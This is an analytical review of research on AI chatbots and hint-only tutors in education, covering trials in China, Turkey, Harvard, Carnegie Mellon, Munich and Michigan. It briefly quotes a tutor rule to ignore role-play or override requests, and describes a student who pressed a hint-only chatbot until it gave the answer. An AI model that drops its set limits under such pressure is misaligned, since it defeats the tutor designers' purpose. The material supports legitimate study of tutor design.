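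Even if pupils who took up AI had similar scores beforehand to those who didn't, another event at the time they took it up could have lowered their marks. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, suggests that some pupils may have turned to AI after their parents left to find work elsewhere, which is common in parts of China and harms children's schoolwork. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would also affect pupils without AI, and only five pupils without AI saw their average fall by more than 20% over six months. The same reasoning applies to a new smartphone, which could give a pupil both a chatbot and a constant distraction. Pupils presumably got phones in 2022 and 2023 too, when few used AI, and hardly anybody's marks collapsed. Demombynes accepts that other events can't explain the whole drop but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat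 smaller than 20%.

AI users lost a fifth of their marks but saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Missed homework alone does not easily explain so large a loss. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework is especially valuable practice. They also suspect that pupils who hand over their weekend assignments to AI do the same with smaller weekday tasks, and then get less out of lessons that build on earlier material.

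The differences between subjects are also puzzling, because losses weren't largest where pupils reported using AI most. Losses averaged 27% in the social sciences, 22% in maths and the sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Pupils mostly reported using AI for maths (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% used it for any other subject. So at most about half of AI users used it for geography, one of the subjects with the largest losses. If those pupils accounted for the whole loss, they must have lost around half their marks. It seems more likely that pupils used AI more widely than they said, or that their work suffered even in subjects where they didn't use it. The second possibility would fit a general decline in study habits, which AI or something else might have caused.

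Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. This pattern would appear if AI use caused the losses, but also if pupils who were losing interest in school used AI the most.

### Why 1.4 standard deviations looks so large

The 20% loss in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations. Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

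Part of the effect's size comes from averaging across subjects. A pupil who is strong in maths and weak in history can have the same average as one with the opposite strengths, so averages vary less than marks in any one subject. In this county, the standard deviation was about 15 points for the monthly average, but between 21 and 43 points for individual subjects. A loss of 20 points in every subject also lowers the average by 20 points. That is about 1.4 standard deviations for the average, but 0.7 for a typical single subject, where the standard deviation is 29 points.

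Most other studies test one subject, so their results are best compared with the single-subject figures. In maths, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Riley (2026) compares the 1.4 figure with an estimated loss of 0.25 standard deviations in maths among US pupils after the pandemic. The maths loss in the Chinese county was still more than three times as large as the US loss.

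Averaging usually reduces the spread by less than half, though, because pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, which keeps their averages apart. If averaging eight subjects halves the spread, the correlation between subjects must be only about 0.15. Such a weak correlation might also explain why so few averages fell sharply among pupils without AI, even though a 20% fall in one subject occurred in about 4% of monthly observations. But an illness or a family crisis should lower several marks at once. None of this shows that the result is wrong, but it is odd enough that other researchers should examine the marks before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

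### Pupils who outsourced their homework

Strömberg and colleagues didn't see the pupils' chats, but inferred from homework times that most users were outsourcing, meaning they had the AI complete their assignments. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer tended to get better marks in both homework and exams. More than half of the AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes, with very high homework marks and very low exam marks. Pupils who were simply rushing would have done badly in both homework and exams. The homework marks were also about what the chatbots would have earned on similar questions.

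The researchers therefore counted AI users as outsourcing if they finished in under 50 minutes, and as fully outsourcing if they finished in under 45. By this rule, 58% of users outsourced and 34% fully outsourced. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the figures were 81% and 50%. The 50% is a share of these longer-term users, who can't have made up more than about 40% of all pupils, but Riley treats it as a share of all pupils.

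As a result, a parent or teacher who saw only the homework marks would have misjudged which children were struggling. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks did worst in the exams.

The remaining users spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment and scored about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. Their homework marks were higher than those of the same non-users, so they were evidently using AI for some of the work. They had been about average before they started using it, so they were probably not just the strongest pupils.

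According to Riley, the Google researcher Blake Richards concluded that AI isn't really the problem, because pupils who use it do at least as well as other pupils who study for the same amount of time. Riley rightly objects that this comparison removes the main finding. If AI harms pupils by leading them to do less work, comparing only those who did the same amount of work will hide the harm.

Even comparing pupils with equal homework times may make AI look better than it is. A pupil who would have spent 75 minutes on an assignment alone might spend 60 with a chatbot. Her homework time is then normal, and her exam marks may match those of pupils who always took 60 minutes, but she might have done better without AI. Very long homework sessions had almost disappeared among AI users. Strömberg told Riley by email that only 20 of them ever spent 75 minutes or more, each in a single month. Among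 those who had used AI for more than five months, only four spent more than 65 minutes.

A school might respond to these results by enforcing longer homework times. Strömberg and colleagues think this could help if the pupils who kept working for an hour did so because their parents watched them more closely. If those pupils instead knew better how to learn with AI, longer hours alone might do little for the others, who could still copy a chatbot's answers in the first ten minutes.

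The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. It also shrank among a fixed group of early users, so the change didn't come from a different kind of pupil taking up AI. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting. Riley doubts that the trend will last, because companies now market AI agents that can complete whole tasks with even less student involvement than a chatbot needs.

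### A course in critiquing research papers

University students may have better reasons to do their own work, and that work is often harder to mark as right or wrong. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati followed 68 students across two runs of a third-year research methods course. For most assignments, students read a paper, wrote a critical summary and prepared discussion points, such as weaknesses in the research or ways to improve it. They could use AI if they reported their prompts and the output. The teachers graded the assignments only for completion, then set three midterm exams in which students did the same kind of work without help.

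Only 23 students reported using AI at all. The table compares those who had used it before each exam with those who had not.

| Average exam score | No AI use so far | Some AI use so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm 1 | 79.6% | 71.2% | 8.4 points |
| Midterm 2 | 74.7% | 70.6% | 4.1 points |
| Midterm 3 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.8 points |

Only the first gap was statistically significant. It is also the hardest to interpret, because there was no exam before the course began, and the students who used AI from the start may already have been weaker. The Chinese pupils, by contrast, had matched their classmates before they took up AI.

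One student's record shows how such self-selection works. The student used no AI before the first midterm and scored 65%, about 15 points below the average for non-users. From then on, the student had AI summarise the papers for every assignment, and scored 48% and then 38%. Park and colleagues think that relying on summaries may have weakened the student's ability to work through new material. They may well be right, but the student was already struggling before using AI and might have kept falling behind without it. The first low score counted towards the non-users' average and the next two towards the AI users', so the student would have lowered the users' average even if the summaries had done no harm.

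Park and colleagues also divided the users by how they mainly used AI. Seven mostly gave it their own drafts or ideas to check or polish, while 14 mostly had it summarise the paper, suggest ideas or write the answer. The first group scored about 10 points higher on the first midterm, but the groups scored similarly after that. Individual results showed no simple pattern either. One heavy user tried every kind of help except having the AI write the answer, and improved from 69% to 79%. Two others, who often had it write the answer, improved from 54% to 78% and from 65% to 76%.

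The groups are too small to show which uses are best, and the categories are uncertain. When two researchers first sorted the students' reports independently, they agreed barely more often than by chance. They then settled the final labels by discussion.

Park and colleagues see the narrowing gap as a sign that most students learned to use AI without harming their work. Because the exams closely resembled the assignments, students could see the harm their habits were doing. That is plausible for the 16 light users, who relied on AI less as the course went on. But the seven who used it for at least half of their assignments were seven or eight points behind the light users throughout. The gap between users and non-users halved at the second midterm mainly because the non-users' scores dropped by five points. The Chinese pupils also had regular exams on recent material, and most of them didn't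 correct their habits.

### Learning to write proofs

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) could separate the effect of access to AI tools from the effect of students' choices, at least for part of a course. They studied 153 undergraduates learning to write mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University in the US. The students got two AI tools at the same time. One was a chatbot that accepted any maths question and was instructed to give hints instead of full answers, though students could press it for more. The other commented on a student's proof, and worked only if the student had written one.

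Between the first and second midterms, 75 randomly chosen students had the tools and the other 78 did not. Those with access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next exam, which everybody took without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7, so the tools are unlikely to have helped much on the exam. But the course didn't forbid other AI for homework, and some of the 78 students without these tools may have used ChatGPT.

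After the second midterm, all students had both tools and chose how much to use them. Chen and colleagues compared students with equal scores on that exam and equal confidence at the start. For every 100 more messages students sent to the chatbot, they scored an average of 3.0 points lower on the third midterm. Students who requested more feedback on written proofs scored slightly higher, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

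Chatbot use could be linked to lower exam scores because struggling students ask for more help, even if the chatbot does no harm. Two students might both score 70% on the second midterm and feel equally confident after the first. One then understands the next topic, while the other is baffled, sends the chatbot 150 messages in search of help, and scores 4.5 points lower on the exam. In Chen and colleagues' model, this gap would look like the usual effect of 150 messages, because the model has no measure of how well either student understood the new topic.

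Students who need help do seem to ask for more of it. Among students with the same exam score, those one point lower on a seven-point confidence scale sent the chatbot many more messages and also requested more feedback on their proofs. If struggling students use both tools more, and only chatbot use is associated with lower scores, there is more reason to suspect that the chatbot itself lowers scores. However, the two tools may have attracted different kinds of struggling student, because those who didn't know how to begin a proof had nothing to submit for feedback and could only use the chatbot.

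Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between low confidence and low exam scores was accounted for by heavier chatbot use. Between students one point apart in confidence, heavier chatbot use accounted for a difference of about 0.6 exam points, compared with 4.2 points unrelated to chatbot use or earlier exam scores. Even if chatbot use caused all 0.6 points, it would explain only a small part of why less confident students did worse.

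In the conversations, some students handed the reasoning over to the chatbot. One asked it to solve a problem, promising to "try to make sense of your solution". When the chatbot gave a formula and invited the student to check it, the student asked it to do the next step. Another student described an attempt to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks and asked what was wrong with it. The attempt left out hands such as those with two jacks and two sevens, but the chatbot suggested that it counted some hands more than once.

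The formula in the first conversation was wrong too. Some students may have lost marks because of the chatbot's mistakes, which is a different problem from students doing too little of the work. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. They are also better at writing complete proofs when students ask.

Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, and suggest tools that require students to make an attempt first. The recommendation is sensible but goes further than their evidence. The students with early access got both tools at once, so the randomised part of the study can't show whether one was better. To find out, researchers would have to give some students only the chatbot and others only the feedback tool.

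### Does reliance feed on itself?

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students and propose a loop in which trust in AI leads to routine use, which in turn leads to less reflection. For this to be a loop, less reflection would also have to lead to more trust, which could happen if students who stop checking AI's output also stop noticing its errors.

A single survey can't establish that trusting AI leads students to use it more and reflect less, because it measures everything at the same time. The same pattern would appear if the order were reversed. Students who never liked reflecting on their work might take up AI to save effort, and come to trust it because they use it every day. A heavy workload could also produce both the routine use and the lack of reflection, even if trust played no part.

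Researchers would need to question the same students repeatedly to see whether those whose trust in AI rises later use it more and then reflect less. Better still, they could show a random half of the students some of the AI's mistakes and see whether that half then used it less. In the Chinese county, homework times fell steadily in the months after pupils took up AI, which could mean that a habit was forming or just that pupils were getting better at using the chatbots. The records don't measure trust.

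### A trial that lasted a whole course

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial in which researchers randomly assigned access to an AI tutor built into a course. The trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large public university in the US. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. Because access was assigned at random, struggling students' tendency to seek out AI can't explain the drop. But final grades often include coursework, so they are a less reliable measure of unaided performance than a supervised exam.

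Access also reduced students' activity on the university's online learning platform by 0.90 standard deviations, and the trial's researchers suggest the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying. This could explain the contrast with *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, in which access to ChatGPT raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Students in that experiment used ChatGPT for at most 35 minutes in a supervised room, and spent as long on the task as the students without it. Over a whole course, students with an AI tutor can cut back on the reading and exercises they would otherwise do.

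## Tutors that give hints instead of answers

Much of the harm described so far seems to come from learners asking for answers, so an obvious remedy is an AI that won't give them. Hint-only tutors use the same kind of language model as ordinary chatbots, but their designers instruct them to guide students towards a solution without revealing it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) compared such a tutor with an ordinary chatbot in a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey.

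The trial took place in autumn 2023 in the maths classes of one large school, in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. The teacher began by reviewing a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solving an example or two on the board. Pupils then worked on practice problems and finished with a closed-book exam, without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one from the practice, so pupils who had understood the practice problems were well prepared. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

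The groups differed only in how they practised. Pupils in the control classes had their notes and textbook. Pupils in the other classes also had a laptop with one of two GPT-4 tools. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor gave hints. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, but the school had placed pupils in those classes at random, so the groups should have been alike. The main analysis left out honours classes, which the school fills differently.

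### How the guarded tutor worked

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both tools. The researchers gave GPT Base the practice problem and told it to tutor the student and "follow the student's instructions carefully", so a student who asked for a solution would usually get one.

GPT Tutor had much longer instructions. It had to ask what the pupil had done so far and where they were stuck, and give no help until the pupil replied. Its first hint had to reveal as little as possible, and it could reveal more if the pupil still struggled. A hint could go one step beyond the pupil's own work, but it could never give the full solution. The researchers also told GPT Tutor to ignore requests to play a role or override its instructions. When a pupil typed in an answer, it had to say whether the answer was right. If a pupil found the answer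 without guidance, it had to ask them to explain their working.

For each problem, teachers wrote notes for GPT Tutor with one or more correct solutions, the mistakes pupils were likely to make, and how to respond to them. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The notes contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps leading to it. The teachers suggested starting with a question about the slopes of parallel lines, and warned that a pupil might take the slope to be 2, the number in front of x. The slope is 2/3, because the equation rearranges to y = (2/3)x + 5/3.

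Suppose a pupil opens this problem and types "what is the answer?" GPT Base works out the slope, puts in the point and replies with the finished equation, which the pupil can copy down after one message. GPT Tutor instead asks what the pupil knows about the slopes of parallel lines. The pupil replies that they are equal, so the slope must be 2. GPT Tutor points out that the equation isn't in the form y = mx + c yet and asks the pupil to rearrange it. By then the pupil has found a mistake but still has to work out the equation.

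### Better practice but no better exam scores

The averages below are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades, among other things:

| Average score | Notes and textbook only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Pupils who practised with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group during practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those who practised with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and about the same in the exam.

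The 17% loss is relative and amounts to 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had committed to in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 points. The evidence that GPT Base did harm is therefore good, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

The guarded tutor, GPT Tutor, removed the measured harm without raising exam scores. Its pupils averaged 0.4 points below the control group, with a plausible range from about 3 points below to 2 above, so any benefit was probably small. They scored 2.8 points higher than pupils who used GPT Base. The reported range for that difference, 0.5 to 5.2 points, is probably too narrow because it doesn't account for pupils in the same class tending to score alike. Fan concludes that the trial suggests, but does not establish, that the design of an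 AI tool can reduce the harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that generative AI makes it harder for students to learn, but in this trial that applies only to GPT Base.

Surprisingly, pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice but learned no more than the control group. One possible reason is that GPT Tutor told them whether an answer was right, so they could keep trying until it accepted one. Another is that a hint at each step can get a pupil through a problem without practice at deciding what to do next, a skill the exam required. The control group got most of the practice problems wrong but had to make those decisions alone. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right.

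A different hint-only tutor might do better. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says the team tested only one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". The team also tested pupils only minutes after the practice, so the trial can't show whether hints helped them remember the material for longer.

### How much the chatbot's mistakes mattered

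GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. GPT Tutor rarely made such mistakes because it had the teachers' solutions.

These mistakes largely explain why pupils scored higher during practice with hints than with answers. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did (34). A current model would seldom get school maths wrong, so GPT Tutor's large lead during practice probably wouldn't appear today.

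Pupils evidently copied many of the answers. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils who read the working should have spotted the arithmetic mistakes more easily.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that exam scores were lower mainly because pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", which kept them from engaging with the material. GPT Base's wrong answers could also have lowered scores by teaching pupils wrong methods. The researchers think this mattered little, because exam scores were not significantly lower on problems where GPT Base tended to use a wrong method during practice.

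Their estimates don't clearly show how much of the exam loss came from copying and how much from GPT Base's mistakes. In their statistical model, about two points of the loss are linked to the mistakes. About 3.5 points would remain if GPT Base made none, but a loss of that size could be due to chance. GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores also seemed to vary with GPT Base's error rates, even though GPT Tutor's pupils never saw those errors, so the error rates must partly reflect other differences between the problems. Copying is still the most likely main cause, especially since Liu and colleagues later found a similar loss with an assistant that gave correct answers.

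### What pupils typed and what they thought they had learned

Bastani and colleagues sorted the first message each pupil sent about each problem. With GPT Base, the share of these messages that only asked for the answer rose from 29% in the first session to 36% in the fourth, while the share that only repeated the question fell from 38% to 26%. Few pupils asked for help in other ways, even though the researchers counted messages such as "can u solve this question" as asking for help.

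Pupils using GPT Tutor asked for the answer in only 6% of their first messages in the first session, and such requests were not among the three most common types in later sessions. By the fourth session, pupils attempted an answer in 24% of first messages and asked for help working out how to solve the problem in 22%. Pupils also sent more messages and spent 13% longer with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. In Fan's terms, changing the assigned condition *Z* seems to have changed *A*, the parts of the thinking that pupils did themselves.

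It is harder to tell how much more the pupils thought. Bastani and colleagues see the messages as a sign that pupils learned to use GPT Tutor more substantively over time, but attempted answers already made up 27% of first messages in the first session. An attempt could be as short as "the answer is 456", which might come from careful work or a guess. The requests for help mostly followed a template, so they aren't good evidence of thought either.

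Pupils were poor judges of how the AI tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam than the control group, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor rated their own performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups scored about the same. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have an AI's help. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor offered almost four minutes more than the control group, and those who had used GPT Base offered just over two minutes more. A school that chose a tutor by asking pupils what helped them could easily pick one that didn't improve their learning.

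### A physics tutor that outperformed a class

A Harvard trial that Kestin and colleagues published in 2025 had a much better result. It compared AI-supported lessons in an introductory physics course with active learning, in which students work on problems with their peers and get feedback from the lecturer before hearing explanations and short lectures. According to KQED, the AI tutor, called PS2 Pal, used the same activities and feedback notes that Kestin had planned to use in class. Kestin also instructed it to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer.

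Students learned more, and faster, from the AI-supported lessons than from the classes. Miller and Kestin describe the learning gains as "approaching a standard deviation", which would be very large for a change in teaching method.

No group in this trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that hints work better than answers. PS2 Pal also gave students the answer eventually, so clear explanations may have contributed as much to the result as making students think first. The Turkish trial changed only the practice after a teacher's review, whereas the Harvard trial replaced a whole lesson on new material. A student alone with a tutor can spend ten minutes on one confusing idea, which a lecturer with a full class can't always allow. That could produce a large gain even if the tutor's rules about answers made no difference.

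Harvard students are also unusually well prepared, and may be better at using hints than the average high-school pupil. The result does show that a carefully prepared AI tutor can teach more than a good class, at least in some lessons, but it isn't evidence that a school could get the same result by telling a chatbot to withhold answers.

### A programming tutor tested against ChatGPT

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) compared a hint-only tutor, an ordinary chatbot and no AI in a single trial. Their tutor, Iris, can see the programming exercise and the student's code, and gives hints without full solutions. In a 90-minute session, students on an introductory course had to write a program that splits a sum into parts and calculates them at the same time. The control group could use ordinary web resources. TUM's *Study Results* reports these averages for the 275 students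 in the analysis:

| | No AI | Iris | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 96 | 91 | 88 |
| Exercise score | 29.9% | 57.5% | 71.8% |
| Frustration | 4.09 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.42 | 2.82 | 2.64 |

Both AI groups did much better on the exercise than the control group, and ChatGPT users did better than Iris users. All three groups improved on a knowledge test, but the differences between groups on that test and on a code comprehension test could be due to chance.

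However, the trial had only about 90 students in each group, so it could easily have missed differences in learning smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The loss with GPT Base in Turkey was only half that size, so the two trials don't contradict each other. The researchers also used quality filters to exclude 177 of the original 452 participants. If the filters removed more weak students from one group than another, the comparison could be biased, as it was in Liu and colleagues' first experiment.

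TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "comfort trap", in which smooth progress hides weaker engagement and less learning. Students did rate ChatGPT as easier to use and more helpful for solving problems with the exercise. But the trial didn't find that ChatGPT users learned less than Iris users, so the claim about learning goes beyond the results.

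TUM also reports that only Iris increased motivation. Iris users were significantly more motivated than the control group and ChatGPT users were not, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT users could be due to chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that hints motivate students more than answers do.

Scores were slightly more spread out with ChatGPT (standard deviation 39.7 points) than with Iris (37.4). Many ChatGPT users probably scored near the top while a smaller number failed almost completely. These figures do not fit another claim, that ChatGPT pushed scores together at the top while Iris left them spread out, so that students who understood the material still did better. If that claim held, marks from practice with Iris could help teachers see who needed help.

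Students can also come to rely on a tutor that gives only hints. In an earlier survey of 121 Iris users, 43% said they would find it challenging to solve the exercises without it. *Iris* (2024) nevertheless concludes that students confidently rely on their own skills for exams. There is reason to doubt this conclusion, because it is based on students' self-reports and the Turkish pupils misjudged their own learning.

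### Students who ignore reflective prompts

A tutor can also ask too much of students, as in the trial with 329 students that Fan describes. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which students on a design and programming course wrote study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, and received AI feedback on their drafts.

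One example was a question about media queries, which adapt a web page to different screens. The directive feedback was an instruction to replace an implausible wrong option with a new one, which it supplied. The reflective feedback was a question about whether all the wrong options belonged to the same category or one might stand out. The mixed feedback combined instructions and questions.

| | Reflective | Directive | Mixed |
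|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts revised after feedback | 12.1% | 21.1% | 27.5% |
| Final quality (out of 5) | 3.72 | 3.62 | 3.75 |

Students revised significantly less with reflective feedback than with directive or mixed feedback. They revised most with mixed feedback, but the difference between mixed and directive feedback could be due to chance. All the differences in the quality of their work could also be due to chance, so the extra revisions didn't measurably improve it. The extra revisions may not have taught students more either, since a student could follow the directive feedback by pasting in the AI's suggested option.

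Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students may have thought about the reflective prompts and decided not to change their work. They point out that students in this group spent about as long on the feedback as the others. But students typically submitted their work only about a minute after receiving the feedback, and the suggestions alone were nearly 100 words long, so most students can't have spent much of that minute reflecting.

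Students may make better use of reflection when the task requires them to write something down. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, tested this with 1,176 first-year science students in 48 course sections at four universities. The students wrote and revised three short scientific arguments over several weeks. The AI groups got feedback from a tool based on GPT-5, which could criticise a draft but not rewrite it. Ates randomly assigned sections to four kinds of feedback:

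| Feedback | Average improvement in drafts (points) | Later task without AI (4–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI feedback straight away | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then AI feedback | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates' comments, then AI feedback | 4.31 | 12.88 |

The later task was supervised and on a new topic. Students who had received AI feedback straight away improved their drafts more than those who got only classmates' comments, but did no better on this task. Students who had assessed their own drafts first scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on the task than those who got AI feedback straight away. The AI couldn't rewrite drafts, so keeping finished text from students doesn't seem to have been enough to help them later.

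Ates acknowledges that the students who assessed themselves also did more work. No group assessed its own drafts without then getting AI feedback, so self-assessment alone might have produced the whole benefit. The trial still supports asking students to judge their work before they see the AI's feedback, whether or not that feedback helps.

### Getting around the hints

A rule against giving answers is only useful if the model follows it when students push back. Chen and colleagues show an exchange in which a student in the Carnegie Mellon proof course pasted a divisibility problem into the hint-giving chatbot. The chatbot asked guiding questions and suggested a substitution. When the student replied "I don't know, tell me", it did the substitution. When the student then wrote "Tell me the answer", it supplied the factorisation too. The chatbot had by then done much of the proof, and it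 asked the student to explain why the factorisation proved the result.

Some students are stuck and need the next step, which a stricter tutor might refuse to give. The tutor often can't tell them apart from students who want to avoid the work, because both may write "I don't know". In a study with 33 students, TUM found that some Iris users wanted more explicit hints while others appreciated its restraint. If a tutor always refuses to give the next step, students who need more help may switch to another chatbot.

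Tutors that give hints instead of answers have become easier to get since 2025, when OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. These modes are meant to lead students through a problem with questions and explanations, which the ordinary chatbots were not made to do. Microsoft (2025) explains in a review for educators that people first explored the benefits of language models in industry, mainly to raise productivity, whereas educators also have to develop students' critical thinking.

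The trials of GPT Tutor, Iris and the Carnegie Mellon chatbot are only indirect evidence about these modes, because researchers built those tutors for particular courses. GPT Tutor, for example, had teachers' notes on each problem, whereas a general learning mode has to work mostly from what the student types or uploads. Current models can solve most school problems without a teacher's solution, so the lack of notes may matter less than it would have in 2023. But a teacher may still be better than the model at anticipating the mistakes a particular class tends to make.

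A bigger difference is that students can leave a learning mode whenever they like. When OpenAI launched study mode, students could turn it off mid-conversation. In the Turkish trial, the laptops opened directly into the assigned tool, and a teacher and another member of staff made sure pupils used nothing else. The trial therefore shows what happens when pupils have to use a guarded tutor, which is usually not the case when students do homework.

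Many students would probably switch. The Munich students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris, and students in TUM's smaller study put efficiency ahead of learning when they were short of time. Students may also ignore an optional tool. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) found that when AI assistance was optional, students requested it for only 1% of the study materials they drafted. They revised far more when feedback was built into the task, and most when they also had to select which suggestions to use.

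Even a perfect learning mode would protect only the students who used it. Suppose an ordinary chatbot lowers exam scores by five points and a learning mode doesn't lower them at all. If 60% of a class switch to the ordinary chatbot, the class still loses three points on average. Independent researchers could test how well the companies' learning modes protect students in practice by making one the default in randomly chosen classes and letting students turn it off. They would then have to compare the unaided exam scores of everyone in those classes, including the students who switched, with the scores of classes that had the ordinary chatbot.

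## A data science course that made students try first

Students can abandon a hint-only tutor for a chatbot that gives them the answer. Deferred assistance instead lets students see everything the AI produced, but only after they have made their own attempt. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested this approach with 97 graduate students in an online data manipulation course at the University of Michigan in September 2023.

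In this experiment, students wrote hints instead of receiving them. After two of the course's programming deadlines, each student saw two solutions to a problem from the assignment, side by side. One was the student's own solution if it was correct, or another correct solution if it wasn't. The other was a faulty solution from an earlier year, which software had chosen because it used similar commands. The student had to write a hint that would help whoever wrote the faulty code to fix it, without giving the solution away. To do this, the student had to find the mistakes, work out the misunderstanding behind them, and explain how to correct them.

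The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. In the first week, 30 students wrote their hints with no AI. Another 39 could click a button at any time to see a hint that GPT-4 had written for the same faulty code. The remaining 28 first wrote a hint alone, then read GPT-4's and revised their own. Both AI groups knew that GPT-4's hints might be wrong or incomplete. Students earned 5% of the course grade for completing each exercise, regardless of how good their hints were.

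### Two hints before and after

In one problem, students used data on vaccinated children to calculate the ratio of those who had caught chickenpox to those who had not. If 50 out of 1,000 vaccinated children had caught it (invented numbers), the correct ratio would be 50 to 950, or 0.053. The faulty code also counted the infected children in the denominator, which would give 50 to 1,000, or 0.050. Both figures look plausible, so students couldn't spot the mistake from the output alone.

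A student in the deferred group found this mistake without help. In their first hint, the student stated which children belonged in the denominator and pointed out that the code also included those who had caught chickenpox. After reading GPT-4's hint, the student revised their own to tell the reader to separate the two groups of vaccinated children and then check that the denominator contained only the uninfected ones. Singh and colleagues count this as an improvement because the new version is clearer and more specific. But the first hint had already identified the mistake, so the revision mainly improved the explanation.

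Another student's hint got worse in revision. The faulty code used a column that recorded children's ages at vaccination. In the first version, the student asked whether this was the right column and what it represented, which left the reader something to work out. In the revised version, the student named the column to use instead.

### Better hints at a cost in time

| | No AI | AI on demand | Deferred AI |
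|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that found none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Hint quality compared with no AI (seven-point scale) | – | +0.75 | +1.10 |
| Median minutes, first week | 11.1 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Median minutes, second week | 10.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |

The deferred group wrote significantly better hints than the group without AI, which is good evidence that an attempt followed by AI help produces better hints than no AI. Singh and colleagues also report that deferral led to the best hints, but its lead over AI on demand was only about a third of a point and could be due to chance, so the evidence for that comparison is weak.

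Part of that small lead may have nothing to do with trying first. About 20% of the on-demand group never looked at GPT-4's hint, while everyone in the deferred group had to read it. If those who didn't look missed every mistake as often as students without AI did (45% of the time), the rest of the on-demand group missed every mistake about 20% of the time. Making everyone look would then have lowered the on-demand group's overall rate from 25% to about 20%, closing about 40% of the gap with the deferred group's 12.5%. The deferred group also had to write a second draft, which can improve a hint even without AI.

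The poor results without AI partly reflect a lack of effort. Some students wrote vague hints or overlooked trivial mistakes, and Singh and colleagues suspect that these students only wanted the marks for completion. An equally uninterested student who could see GPT-4's hint could reword it and hand in something much better.

The deferred group took more than twice as long as the others in the first week. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper engagement, since writing two hints should by itself only double the time. In the second week, the difference was no longer significant, even though the deferred group still had to write two hints. These students may have become more efficient. They may also have learned to type a token first hint, knowing that GPT-4's was coming, since a course can't easily make students think about what they enter. The researchers didn't time the two drafts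 separately, so they couldn't tell.

### Harmful revisions and missed errors

Almost everyone in the deferred group changed their hint after reading GPT-4's. About 52% improved it, and about 32% made no major difference to its quality. About 39% made it worse in at least one way, sometimes alongside improvements, by giving away the solution, repeating themselves or adding irrelevant information. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because that mistake wasn't mentioned in GPT-4's hint.

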